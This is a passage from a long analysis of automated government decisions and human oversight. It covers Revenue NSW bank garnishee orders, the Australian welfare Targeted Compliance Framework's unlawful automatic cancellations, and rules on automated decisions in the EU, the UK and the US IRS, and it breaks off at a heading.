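Miller stopped short of finding the sign-off unlawful in the middle period because the officials might have considered what they were approving. Revenue NSW told him that they had suitable rank and training, understood the legal conditions, and knew what each light meant. He had no testimony from the officials to contradict this. His finding therefore covers the paperwork but not what the officials did each day before they approved the list.

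The finding about the later version is also limited. No court had ruled on the system, and Miller preferred the Solicitor General's opinion partly because a public agency can ordinarily rely on such advice. The Solicitor General had also been able to read and answer the other side's opinions, but Emmett and his colleagues had not seen his opinion.

During the investigation, Miller learned that Revenue NSW had used the same system from March 2018 to March 2020 to collect other debts, such as unpaid ambulance bills. The law for these debts only authorised the agency to collect them and did not include the words "is to be taken", so officials had wider discretion. Miller found that the automated version was contrary to law for these debts too, and that the sign-off version was wrong because it carried an unacceptable risk of being unlawful. He suggested that Revenue NSW ask the Solicitor General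 about these debts, but it declined.

A court is unlikely ever to settle whether signing off a list counts as deciding, because people have little to gain by suing. Someone who proved that an order was unlawful might get the money back but would still owe the fine, and Revenue NSW could collect it again.

### What reduced the harm

The arguments about the sign-off concerned whether the orders were lawful, which is a separate question from whether people could still buy food after an order. The best available evidence on the second question is the number of people who complained to the Ombudsman or asked Revenue NSW for a refund.

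| Financial year | Complaints to the Ombudsman | Refund requests | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 220 | 1,236 | |
| 2015–16 | 214 | 1,963 | Full automation, January 2016 |
| 2016–17 | 118 | 870 | Protected bank balance, August 2016 |
| 2017–18 | 96 | 677 | |
| 2018–19 | 40 | 557 | Vulnerability model, September 2018; official's sign-off, March 2019 |
| 2019–20 | 28 | 431 | System suspended from 24 March 2020 |

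Complaints fell by 55% and refund requests by 66% between 2015–16 and 2017–18, although the number of orders was still growing. No official was approving the orders in those years, so the sign-off cannot explain the fall. The NSW Ombudsman thought the longer decline was probably due to Revenue NSW's changes, including the protected balance and a model that screens out vulnerable people.

The protected balance is an amount that the bank must leave in the account. It was $447.70 at first and had risen with inflation to $587.50 by April 2024. The man with $700 in the bank shows how it works. If he owed $2,088, an order in early 2016 would have taken all $700. From August 2016 the bank would have taken $252.30 and left him $447.70. (The 2024 report's summary dates the protected balance to March 2019, but the body of the report gives August 2016, and Johnston also gives 2016.)

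This protection has an advantage over any check at Revenue NSW because the bank applies it at the moment of payment and can see the balance. It also covers people whom nobody has identified as poor. The Ombudsman had suggested it by mid-2014, and received 434 complaints in the two financial years before the agency adopted it.

This protection depends on banks following the instruction, and the Ombudsman still receives complaints from people left with less than the protected amount. That amount, $587.50, can also be too low for someone on welfare, because federal law protects the welfare payments that went into an account in the previous four weeks, minus any withdrawals in that time. Someone who received $1,800 and withdrew $900 should keep $900. Only the bank can do this calculation, and Revenue NSW's orders did not remind banks to do it until the Ombudsman's 2024 recommendations.

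Other changes may also have reduced complaints. The agency had been adding a $65 fee for every order it sent to a bank, even when it took several orders to collect one debt. It began charging the fee only once per debt, and dropped it for debts under $400. It also told staff to consider the circumstances of people who asked for money back, instead of simply giving them $100. The figures cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the protected balance.

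Revenue NSW introduced the vulnerability model in September 2018. It uses machine learning to estimate how likely a person is to be vulnerable, based on information such as their age, debts, earlier payment plans and time in prison. The agency trained it on 60,000 people whom staff had already identified as vulnerable, out of more than 4 million customer records. Anyone with a score above 35% stays off the list for bank orders, and the agency's hardship team may contact them about a payment plan or writing off the debt. In November 2018 the model excluded about 2,800 people, who together owed up to $27 million.

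Revenue NSW reported that the model was 96% accurate in a 2018 test on 250,000 people. This figure is hard to interpret because it could be the share of all people the model classified correctly or the share of vulnerable people it found. If it is the share of all people, we can learn very little from it, because the 60,000 known vulnerable people made up only about 1.5% of the agency's records, and a model that labelled nobody as vulnerable would be right about roughly 98.5% of those records. Finding 96% of vulnerable people would be much more impressive, though the model would still miss four in every hundred.

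The Ombudsman's two accounts also differ on the test. The NSW Ombudsman wrote in 2024 that the agency had tested the model on the 250,000 people, but in 2021 that the agency had trained it on 250,000 files. A model usually looks better than it is when developers test it on its training files. In the 2021 account, the 96% also applied to a cut-off of 51%, while the agency uses 35% to exclude people. The lower cut-off is more cautious because it can only add people to the protected group.

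The model was trained to recognise people like those Revenue NSW had already accepted as vulnerable, so it could be no better than earlier staff judgements. It may also be less accurate for people who never contacted the agency. The accuracy figure comes from the agency itself, and the Ombudsman did not examine the model's design or use.

Complaints fell again after the sign-off, from 40 in 2018–19 to 28 in 2019–20. But 2019–20 was also the model's first full year, and Revenue NSW suspended the system for the last three months of that year. The sign-off may have stopped some faulty orders, but the one red light in the published example is weak evidence of that, and the 2024 report does not include the number of names officials removed.

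### The suspensions, and what happened next

Revenue NSW first suspended the system on 24 March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. It restarted it on 11 March 2021 for Covid-19 fines only, then ran it without restrictions for six weeks from 1 June. On 13 July it again limited collection to Covid-19 fines, and from 7 December 2021 it stopped collecting those too. The tick-box was in place by the time Revenue NSW restarted the system on 28 May 2022.

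The agency ran that version for about a year, and the Ombudsman received 18 complaints in 2022–23, up from six the year before. At the end of May 2023 the agency suspended the system again, this time because the Ombudsman's counsel had advised that it was unlawful. The pandemic suspensions had spared people from orders without correcting any fault in the system.

In September 2023 Revenue NSW told the Ombudsman that it intended to restart the system once it had made the Solicitor General's adjustments. Accounts from April 2024 conflict on whether it had restarted. The NSW Government stated that there was no suggestion that the agency's "current use" of the system was unlawful, but the journalist How reported in *NSW’s automated debt collection ‘defective’ years after fix* that the system had been suspended since May 2023. Neither account gave a restart date, so they do not establish whether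 the nightly file is running in 2026, or in what form.

The government also described the sign-off as staff reviewing garnishee orders before the agency issues them. A reader could easily take this to mean that someone looks at each order.

Revenue NSW agreed to carry out all of the Ombudsman's recommendations. These included reminding banks about protected welfare payments, publishing information on how to challenge an order, and making clear in the summary report that the list excludes anyone waiting for a decision on writing off their debt. Revenue NSW also agreed to look for anything a person or their representative had told it about their case. Staff would either handle that case by hand or flag it in the summary report, so the official would have to read what the person had said before approving the order.

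## Why can a discretion written into law fail to reach the computer?

At Revenue NSW, an official approved a daily list of thousands of names with no files to read. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF), which penalises job seekers who miss their obligations, appeared to have much stronger safeguards. Before anyone lost their payment for repeated failures, an official considered whether that person had an excuse. From April 2022, the law also let the official decide that cancelling the payment was the wrong response. No official made that decision for more than two years, because the computer stopped the payment as soon as the official had dealt with the excuse.

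### How a job seeker reaches the third penalty

The government introduced the TCF in July 2018. In return for unemployment payments, people must complete tasks called mutual obligations, such as applying for a set number of jobs and attending appointments. For most people, an employment services provider, a company under government contract, sets these tasks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the rules, and Services Australia makes, reduces or cancels the payments.

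The Commonwealth Ombudsman describes the framework's three zones in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025):

- **Green Zone.** Everyone starts here. A failure without a valid reason earns a demerit and moves the person to the Warning Zone.
- **Warning Zone.** After the third demerit, the provider interviews the person to check that the tasks are suitable. After the fifth, Services Australia makes its own assessment. It returns people to the Green Zone if they cannot meet the requirements, and moves them to the Penalty Zone if they can. Six months without a failure also leads back to the Green Zone.
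- **Penalty Zone.** Each failure without a reasonable excuse now costs money. The person loses one week's payment, then two weeks', and then the payment itself. Three months without a failure leads back to the Green Zone.

Cancellation usually comes at the eighth failure, after five demerits and two smaller penalties. The person must then wait four weeks and apply again. In mid-2025 a job seeker with a partner received $715.10 a fortnight (all sums here are in Australian dollars), so the two smaller penalties would have cost about $358 and $715, and the cancellation about $1,430.

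A person can also lose money without reaching the Penalty Zone. According to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks*, someone who misses a task has five business days to give a valid reason or re-engage. If they do neither, their payment goes on hold and they receive a "reconnection requirement", such as contacting their provider. If they meet it within four weeks, they receive the withheld money in full; otherwise, they may lose the payment altogether. People who refuse a suitable job, leave one voluntarily or lose one through misconduct can have their payment cancelled even if they have no demerits.

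### From "must" to "may"

Section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 governs the penalties in the Penalty Zone. Originally, the decision-maker "must" reduce or cancel a person's payment if satisfied that the person had persistently failed to meet their obligations, unless the person had shown a reasonable excuse. Parliament replaced "must" with "may" from 8 April 2022. The decision-maker still had to make the same judgements, but then had a discretion over whether to reduce or cancel the payment.

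Suppose a man who is already behind on his rent misses his eighth appointment because he wrote down the wrong day. He rings his provider that afternoon and attends the next morning. An official could reasonably decide that this mistake is no excuse. The old wording then required the official to cancel his payment, whereas the new wording required the official to consider whether four weeks without money was a sensible response.

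In notes published with the bill, the government gave the similar example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later that day. It said officials would be able to withhold a penalty that would have "no practical effect" or was "otherwise not the appropriate response".

The procedure did not change. A Services Australia official still decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official accepted the excuse, the payment continued. If not, the official recorded a failure in the computer system, which immediately cancelled the payment. The Ombudsman found that the system did not allow for the new decision about whether to cancel, and that officials did not consider it before recording the failure. The law allowed DEWR's secretary, its most senior official, to use computer programs to make decisions, but in these cases neither an official nor the program had assessed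 whether to cancel.

The Ombudsman concluded that both agencies had acted contrary to law. His opinion does not bind them as a court ruling would, but DEWR accepted all seven of his recommendations and Services Australia accepted the five it was responsible for.

According to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures*, the system made 985 payment cancellations affecting 964 people between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. Some outlets give a figure about ten times as high, such as the 9,642 people in IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*. In the Ombudsman's report, a footnote marker "2" follows the number 964, so the copied text reads "9642".

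The correct figure is about 36 cancellations a month nationwide, so the TCF did not have Revenue NSW's volume problem. An official was already considering each person and could have spent a few more minutes deciding whether to cancel.

### Why nobody noticed

DEWR told the Ombudsman that it had meant the amendment to support an existing practice, in which Services Australia sometimes cancelled a payment and then quickly restored it after accepting a late excuse. In its notes to the bill, the government also said it expected no change to processes. The Ombudsman replied that Parliament had nonetheless enacted a broad discretion. He was surely right, because the same notes describe penalties that are inappropriate for any reason, and a late excuse is only one such reason.

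DEWR's policy team knew that the system cancelled payments automatically and assumed that the lawyers knew this too. The lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording would require. DEWR later explained that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions". Its lawyers had therefore drafted a discretion for a person to use, while their colleagues planned to leave the automatic cancellation in place.

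Services Australia nearly caught the problem. In April 2021 it read a draft of the bill, asked for more detail about the removal of "must", and told DEWR that it was "critically important" to meet. After a meeting on 27 April, DEWR wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes and that it understood Services Australia had found no effects on its work. The Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia pursued the question, and the government introduced the bill a month later.

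Later checks had little chance of finding the error. Before each software release, DEWR tested whether the code followed its "business rules", the department's own instructions for how the system should behave. Those rules still called for automatic cancellation, so the code passed. Someone would have had to check the rules against the Act to find the error. Services Australia checked for decisions that the law did not support, but it believed that automatic cancellation was lawful.

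DEWR did find ordinary programming errors, but it could be very slow to fix them. In April 2020 its technical staff discovered that the system was keeping some people in the Penalty Zone too long. DEWR released fixes for this fault and a related one in August and September 2023, by which time the two faults had affected 1,165 people. The fixes caused another error, which led to 99 wrongful penalties for 73 people.

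In June 2025, the consultancy Deloitte reported that it could not give assurance about the integrity of the decisions produced by DEWR's computer system. The system had become increasingly unstable, and its logic did not match the policy or the law. DEWR noted in *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025) that Deloitte did not examine Services Australia's systems or the decisions that people made. The review therefore does not measure how well officials judged people's excuses.

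### The safeguard that never arrived

When Parliament created the discretion, it also required DEWR's secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, a set of legal rules for using technology in employment services. The framework had to cover natural justice (the right to a fair process), human rights, transparency and freedom from bias, privacy, and accessibility, but Parliament set no deadline for making it.

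DEWR worked on a draft of the framework in 2022 and 2023. After the Robodebt inquiry reported in July 2023, the secretary put the draft aside so that it would fit the government's planned general rules on automated decisions. The Ombudsman objected that the secretary could have made the framework and revised it later, which would have given job seekers some protection in the meantime. In 2025 the Ombudsman recommended that the secretary comply with the law.

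DEWR consulted the public on a new draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses in late October, four and a half years after Parliament imposed the duty.

The Ombudsman thought the safeguards could have reduced the risk of the original error. This is plausible, but it would have depended on how DEWR applied them. The draft he saw called for quality checks on the design of automated processes, and DEWR believed it already had such checks. Testing the code further against the same business rules would have produced the same result.

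### Ten months from the warning to the pause

Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped cancellations for persistent failures on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the first warning, and received the final advice in September 2024.

DEWR did not publicly announce the pause. It briefed the Ombudsman's office on 27 November 2024 and mentioned the problem in a data release the next day.

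The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. He was sure it should have stopped in March 2024, when the draft advice had made the problem fairly certain. In his view, DEWR appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers instead of accepting it. If the 985 cancellations were spread evenly over the period, roughly 350 came after the lawyers' first warning, and between about 110 and 150 came after the draft advice.

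The July pause also covered only one kind of cancellation. The system went on to automatically cancel another 45 people's payments under section 42AM, which applies to people who do not reconnect within four weeks of a suspension. The Ombudsman considered that this should not have happened.

In September 2024 DEWR discovered a separate fault in how the system applied section 42AM. The four weeks should have started when the person received notice of the reconnection requirement, but the system counted from the notice of the original failure. As a result, people had two fewer days to save their payment. The fault dated from December 2020, when DEWR introduced the five days for resolving a failure.

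DEWR paused these cancellations too and changed its computer systems so they would no longer stop payments for this reason. It then paused other penalties as its reviews raised further doubts. DEWR's *Payment suspension and cancellation decisions for work refusal failures* covers the last of these pauses, in July 2025.

| Penalty | Paused | Resumed | Length of pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation for persistent failures | 4 July 2024 | Expected January–March 2027 | 30 to 33 months |
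| Cancellation for not reconnecting within four weeks | 24 September 2024 | 26 October 2026 | 25 months |
| Cancellation or non-payment period for leaving a job or losing it through misconduct | 5 March 2025 | Expected January–March 2027 | 22 to 25 months |
| Loss of one or two weeks' payment for persistent failures | 6 March 2025 | Expected January–March 2027 | 22 to 25 months |
| Suspension for refusing a job | 5 July 2025 | 26 October 2026 | Nearly 16 months |
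| Cancellation for refusing a job | 5 July 2025 | Expected January–March 2027 | 18 to 21 months |

These pauses applied to everyone, so nobody had to complain or apply to benefit. But Services Australia told its staff that suspensions for missed obligations, the most common sanction, remained in force. In December 2024, the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), a national welfare body, had called for those suspensions to stop too, and said they affected nearly 240,000 people.

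The Antipoverty Centre, an advocacy group, argued in *Employment secretary admits to questionable legality of Centrelink payment penalties* that stopping only the cancellations could leave people suspended indefinitely, which would harm them much as a cancellation would. Services Australia's staff instructions partly address this concern, because they describe restoring a suspended payment to prevent a cancellation under the paused reconnection rule. If the agency did this every time, a suspension should not have lasted much longer than four weeks. That is still as long as the wait after a cancellation, although a suspended person can get the money back.

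### What reopening the cases found

DEWR reviewed all 985 cancellations for persistent failures. Its staff first read the records held by DEWR, Services Australia and the person's provider. If the original decision had overlooked relevant information in those records, DEWR repaid the lost money. If the records held too little information to judge the cancellation, or if the cancellation appeared appropriate, staff contacted the person and asked about problems such as illness, family violence, unstable housing or a lack of transport.

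By 2 October 2025 DEWR had repaid more than $870,000 to more than 600 people, at least 62% of the 964 affected. The average repayment was around $1,450, close to four weeks' payment for someone with a partner.

The result suggests that useful information was often already on file. An official could have found it before the payment stopped, without contacting anyone. Instead, some people waited up to three and a half years for their money. An official with a proper choice would not necessarily have spared all of the 62%, however. DEWR repaid people because a decision had missed something relevant, and an official who considered it might still have cancelled some of the payments.

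In his second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, published in December 2025, the Ombudsman found that the agencies' strategy for putting things right was not fair or reasonable. He also found that they did not give job seekers clear written explanations of penalties, and that their information about reviews and complaints was hard to understand and use.

All 985 cancellations had the same legal flaw, because no official had exercised the discretion in any of them. But under DEWR's method, people whose records contained nothing helpful had to explain what was happening in their lives on a particular day years earlier. A person could be at a disadvantage simply because a provider had kept poor notes.

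Providers have even more influence earlier in the process, when they judge whether someone has a valid reason for missing a task. Those judgments help determine who collects enough demerits to reach the Penalty Zone. In *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the Ombudsman found that DEWR's oversight of these decisions was poor and lacked transparency. The agencies accepted his eight recommendations, which included monitoring the data for unusual trends, responding to inconsistent or inappropriate decisions, and giving providers guidance on keeping records. Those records also matter for the new discretion, because an official deciding whether to cancel a payment may have to rely on what a provider wrote months earlier.

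Far more people had lost money for leaving a job or being dismissed for misconduct. DEWR identified 8,659 of these penalties, affecting 8,546 people, between April 2022 and March 2025. By August 2026 it had paid about $17,000 in back pay to ten of these people. It was still deciding what to do about the other penalties, so the small number of people paid is not evidence that those penalties were correct.

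For the wider group of cancellations, DEWR is instead using its own data to identify the people most likely to have lost out, and inviting them to claim under a government scheme for losses caused by defective administration. It began sending the invitations in batches in October 2026. People who aren't invited can also apply. An invitation does not guarantee payment. When assessing a claim, DEWR will consider whether the person had found work, was earning too much to qualify or was receiving another government payment.

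This means DEWR does not have to examine thousands of old files before it can pay anyone. It also leaves more of the work to the people affected, and those DEWR's data does not identify have to find out about the scheme themselves.

The scheme covers cancellations under the reconnection rule between 7 December 2020 and 31 December 2025. The end date is odd because DEWR had paused those cancellations fifteen months earlier.

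### Which decisions will officials make?

On 17 December 2025 the government announced funding to involve officials more in the process. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR promised that human decision-makers would consider a job seeker's circumstances "comprehensively" before any decision to reduce or cancel a payment for mutual obligation failures. They would have to consider the risk of homelessness, any experience of family violence, and other barriers to meeting the requirements. DEWR also promised to remove automated decision-making where required by law.

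On 4 August 2026, Simon Duggan, by then DEWR's secretary, announced in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that two provisions would restart on 26 October if testing went well. He confirmed the decision on 19 October, and both provisions restarted a week later. The rest would remain paused until DEWR had put "the necessary safeguards" in place, which he expected to take until the first quarter of 2027.

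Duggan discussed the paused provisions under the heading "Enhanced human decision making", but left out the two that were about to restart. This makes it important to know who decides under each of those two.

The decision to cancel a payment for not reconnecting depends on whether the person met the requirement, or gave a valid reason, within four weeks of being notified. A computer can check the dates, but someone has to judge the reason. DEWR has corrected the dates and rewritten the notices, which now explain what the person must do, by when, and how to ask for a review. Duggan also mentioned better guidance for decision-makers, which suggests that officials have some part in the decision. DEWR's data dictionary says that a missed deadline "usually results in payment cancellation by Services Australia". This could describe an official's decision or an automatic one.

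A person's payment can be suspended for refusing a job only if the job is suitable and the person refused it, failed to accept it or failed to start. They can avoid the suspension by giving a valid reason or re-engaging within five business days. DEWR describes these conditions but does not say who applies them. The Antipoverty Centre notes that providers have a delegated power to stop payments, so their employees may be making some of these decisions.

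DEWR's public explanations therefore do not show that an official considers hardship before either sanction takes effect. This gap is more serious for cancellations, because the December 2025 promise covered every cancellation for mutual obligation failures, and the system had been cancelling payments automatically under the reconnection rule in 2024. Services Australia may now have officials review each case, but DEWR has not shown this publicly.

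### The case for restarting, and the case against

DEWR argues for restarting the provisions in stages because they need different repairs. The two it restarted mainly needed changes to software, notices and guidance. The others need officials who are ready to exercise a discretion, and Duggan said he would restart them only when he was satisfied that the process would follow the law. He also pointed out that DEWR is responsible for operating the system Parliament enacted. That responsibility limits how long a department can leave penalties suspended, but Parliament also required the Digital Protections Framework, which DEWR had still not made when the two provisions restarted.

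Before the restart, DEWR also removed all of job seekers' recorded failures and lifted all active suspensions, so no old mistakes carried over into the repaired system.

Welfare groups doubted that the framework could be repaired. When DEWR paused more penalties in March 2025, ACOSS (2025) demanded that the government abolish the framework. In *Employment services “punishment without trial” is back* (2026), the Greens objected to both provisions that DEWR planned to restart. The party argued that someone who has not responded after four weeks without money is probably in serious trouble, perhaps in hospital or homeless. It also considered the rules on refusing work vague, and thought it unfair to expect job seekers to prove that a job was unsuitable.

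The point about silence is persuasive because a person can keep the payment by giving a valid reason, but someone who is seriously ill may be unable to give one. Clearer notices will not help if the person never opens them. An official who looked at the file or telephoned might find out what had happened, which would be a good reason to have an official check each case before cancelling. DEWR could reply that it cannot keep paying people indefinitely without hearing from them, but that would justify cancelling only after a proper attempt at contact.

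The Greens also complained that Duggan's plan did nothing about providers, which the party believes have a financial incentive to threaten people with penalties. Duggan listed progress on the Ombudsman's recommendations, including staff training, process mapping, clearer information about complaints, and an agreement between the agencies on drafting laws. He did not mention closer monitoring of providers' decisions, which the Ombudsman had asked for eight months earlier.

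It is too early to tell whether the restarted provisions work properly. A person who missed a task on 26 October 2026 would have five business days to resolve it, then four weeks to reconnect. Because old failures and suspensions were cleared, the first cancellations under the reconnection rule should not come before about the end of November.

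## When does the law require a person to decide?

The duty to involve a person came from the words "only if satisfied" in the New South Wales fines statute and "may" in the welfare statute behind the Targeted Compliance Framework. Some other laws deal with automated decisions more directly. They differ in what an official must do and when, and several require nothing of an official until the affected person objects.

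### The European ban and its exception for governments

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards.

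The exception most useful to governments covers decisions that a law authorises. The GDPR's preamble gives monitoring fraud and tax evasion as an example. A country can therefore pass a law that allows a computer to stop benefits.

The text of Article 22 guarantees "human intervention" only for decisions based on a contract or consent. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a law authorising automated decisions must also give people the right to human intervention, to state their view and to challenge the result. But the human intervention can come after the agency has acted.

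The case, usually known as SCHUFA, was mainly about what counts as a decision. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and the lenders made the decisions.

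The Court disagreed and ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan almost every time the score was too low. The judges also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not explain a score it did not calculate.

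This conclusion depends on how the banks behaved (Verfassungsblog, 2023). MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* notes that the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case.

The same reasoning could apply to a benefit agency. Suppose a system flags 1,000 people's benefits for cancellation, and an official looks at the list and cancels 995 of them. The official appears to be drawing strongly on the flags, so the flagging might count as the decision. But the Court did not set a percentage, and the official might have agreed so often because the flags were right. Someone would have to find out what the official read before agreeing. The Court's worry about a gap is also weaker here, because an agency that runs its own system can explain both the flag and the cancellation.

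### The United Kingdom: automate first, review on request

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but Parliament has replaced Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*).

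Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations can generally make significant decisions this way if they tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The rules are stricter for sensitive information such as health records. An agency that wants to use a computer to decide disability benefits from medical data needs either the person's explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest and a law that requires or authorises the decision.

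Under both British and European rules, a government can let a computer decide alone, and the person affected can then ask for an official to review the decision. The main difference is that an EU country normally needs a law that authorises the automation and includes safeguards, while the British Act gives a general permission.

The word "meaningful" decides which processes need these safeguards, and the ICO explained it in a draft published on 31 March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person involved in a decision should:

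- review it at a point when the review can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

A person should review the relevant information for every decision before the organisation applies it. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unreviewed, and designing the system or typing in the data does not count as review. A personnel manager who checks the clocking-in data before warning an employee about lateness would meet this requirement. Revenue NSW's daily sign-off probably would not, because the official could not consider the information on each of 7,386 people.

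The draft may also leave a loophole for simple systems. The ICO does not treat a computer as making a decision if it only applies a rule that a human has already set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. An agency could argue that its computer does the same when it stops benefits for everyone whose recorded income exceeds a limit. That argument looks weak in the case of Dana, described at the start, because the system had to match her with an employer's records and conclude that she had hidden wages. The ICO also lists penalties, fines and the refusal of benefits among decisions with legal effects. But the draft does not say how to distinguish applying a simple rule from making an evaluation, and many enforcement systems consist only of rules.

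The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final version later in the year, with a statutory code to follow. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that define what counts as meaningful involvement. These could exclude a tick-box sign-off or approve one.

Human *intervention*, by contrast, is a review that the affected person asks for after an automated decision, according to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). The reviewer needs access to the original data, must consider any new evidence and must be able to change the result. The organisation has to act without undue delay and within a month, or within three months if the request is complex.

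People can go a long time without a benefit while they wait for a review. If these rules applied to Dana and she asked for a review on 24 July, the day of her first missed payment, the agency would have until 24 August, by which time she would have missed three payments worth $1,800. If the agency used the full extension, the deadline would be 24 October and she would have missed seven payments worth $4,200, as many as she missed while waiting for her appeal. None of the Act's four safeguards requires the agency to keep paying her in the meantime, though ministers could add one that does.

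### The United States: a supervisor for people, none for computers

Section 6751(b) of the US tax code requires a supervisor's written approval when an employee of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) proposes a penalty. Congress enacted the rule in 1998 to stop IRS staff from threatening penalties as a bargaining chip, according to Holland & Knight's *Final Regulations Issued on Penalty Supervisory Approval* (2025). Congress exempted a few named penalties and any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means".

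The exemption makes sense if the only danger is that officials will use threats to bargain, since a computer doesn't do that, but it makes less sense if mistakes are also a concern.

The IRS has held since at least 2002 that a penalty needs no approval if a computer handles it from start to finish (Procedurally Taxing, *When Is A Penalty Automatically Calculated Through Electronic Means?*). The US Tax Court agreed in *Walquist* (2019), a case about a couple who had ignored the agency's letters. The court ruled that the exemption covers penalties a computer sets "without human review" (ruling reproduced in Tax Notes, *Tax Court Upholds Deficiencies, Imposes Frivolous Argument Penalty*).

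The penalty in *Walquist* was a matter of arithmetic, as the court emphasised in a passage quoted in Current Federal Tax Developments' *Supervisory Review Not Required for Substantial Underpayment Penalty*. It applies if an individual understates their tax by more than $5,000 or 10% of the correct amount, whichever is greater. For example, someone who owes $40,000 in tax but reports $32,000 has a shortfall of $8,000, which is above the $5,000 threshold, so the penalty is 20% × $8,000 = $1,600. If the IRS has the right figures, applying the penalty requires no judgement. In *152 TC No 8*, the US Tax Court also applied the exemption to a fixed penalty for a company's late return.

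*Piper Trucking* (2023) was harder. An employer had not filed wage forms for 2015, and Camp (2023), in *Lesson From The Tax Court*, sets out the range of penalties:

| Circumstances | Penalty per form | Yearly cap |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 30 days late | $50 | $500,000 |
| Later, but by 1 August | $100 | $1.5 million |
| After 1 August, or never | $250 | $3 million |
| "Intentional disregard" of the duty to file | $500 | None |

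The Tax Court held that no supervisor had to approve a penalty the IRS charged Piper, an employer. According to Tax Notes' *No Approval Required for Automatically Calculated Penalty*, the court reasoned that a computer program had determined the penalty without human intervention. The Social Security Administration sends employers two warnings about missing forms and then refers those who do not answer to the IRS. The IRS's computer automatically sends each of them a letter proposing the highest penalty, which for 20 missing forms is $10,000 instead of $5,000. Piper did not reply to its letter of May 2018, and the IRS charged the penalty in March 2019.

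Whether an employer broke a rule on purpose is a judgment, not a calculation. The computer multiplied $500 by the number of forms, but someone at the IRS had already decided to treat silence as intent. Camp sums this up: "What an IRS employee may not do individually, the IRS may do institutionally". He accepts that the IRS needs bulk processing and that two ignored warnings might justify presuming intent. He suggests requiring officials to justify the programmed rule when they design it, so that supervisory review happens when the choice is made. Courts could also limit the exemption to default penalties that need no further information about the taxpayer.

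The IRS's *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024) kept a broad exemption from supervisor approval for automatic penalties. The rules apply to penalties charged on or after 23 December 2024. A penalty counts as automatic if a computer generates the notice proposing it. It stops being automatic only if the taxpayer sends a reply challenging the penalty or the underlying tax, and an IRS employee considers that reply before the agency charges the penalty or issues a formal notice of deficiency. In one of the IRS's examples, no supervisor has to approve the penalty because the taxpayer asks for more time, gets it, and then sends nothing else.

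A member of the public objected that the IRS could avoid the supervisor-approval rule by ignoring its mail. The IRS answered that its policy is to consider evidence fully and fairly, and that if no employee had considered the reply, there would be no one whose supervisor could approve the penalty. This follows from the wording of the statute, but it means that a taxpayer can do everything right and still get no supervisor's review because the agency did not read the letter.

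Even when the rule applies, it can require very little. The supervisor does not need to use any particular words, or even sign. In another example, a supervisor's signature on a cover memo sending a disputed case to the IRS's appeals office counts as approval of the penalty. That signature is no better evidence of real thought than the ticked box at Revenue NSW. The IRS rejected requests for stricter formalities because it thought they would help people escape penalties they deserved.

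The courts disagree about when a supervisor must approve a penalty. The Tax Court has generally required approval before the IRS formally tells the taxpayer about the penalty. Several appeals courts accept it as long as the supervisor can still refuse. The 2024 regulations adopt the later deadline, which normally falls just before the IRS mails the notice that lets a taxpayer go to the Tax Court. If the taxpayer cannot go to that court before the penalty is charged, the supervisor must approve it by the time the IRS charges it. Either way, the supervisor reviews the penalty before the IRS acts, but practitioners objected that the review may come too late to stop an employee from using the threat of a penalty in negotiations. Some also warned that the regulations might not survive a legal challenge, according to Holland & Knight.

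This protection often goes to the people best able to look after themselves. A contributor to Tax Notes complained that sophisticated taxpayers receive "layers of review" while the least sophisticated get an automatic penalty. An article in Tax Notes warned that *Walquist* could harm many poor taxpayers, because the program in that case handles claims for the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-paid workers.

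### Two Australian bills that point in opposite directions

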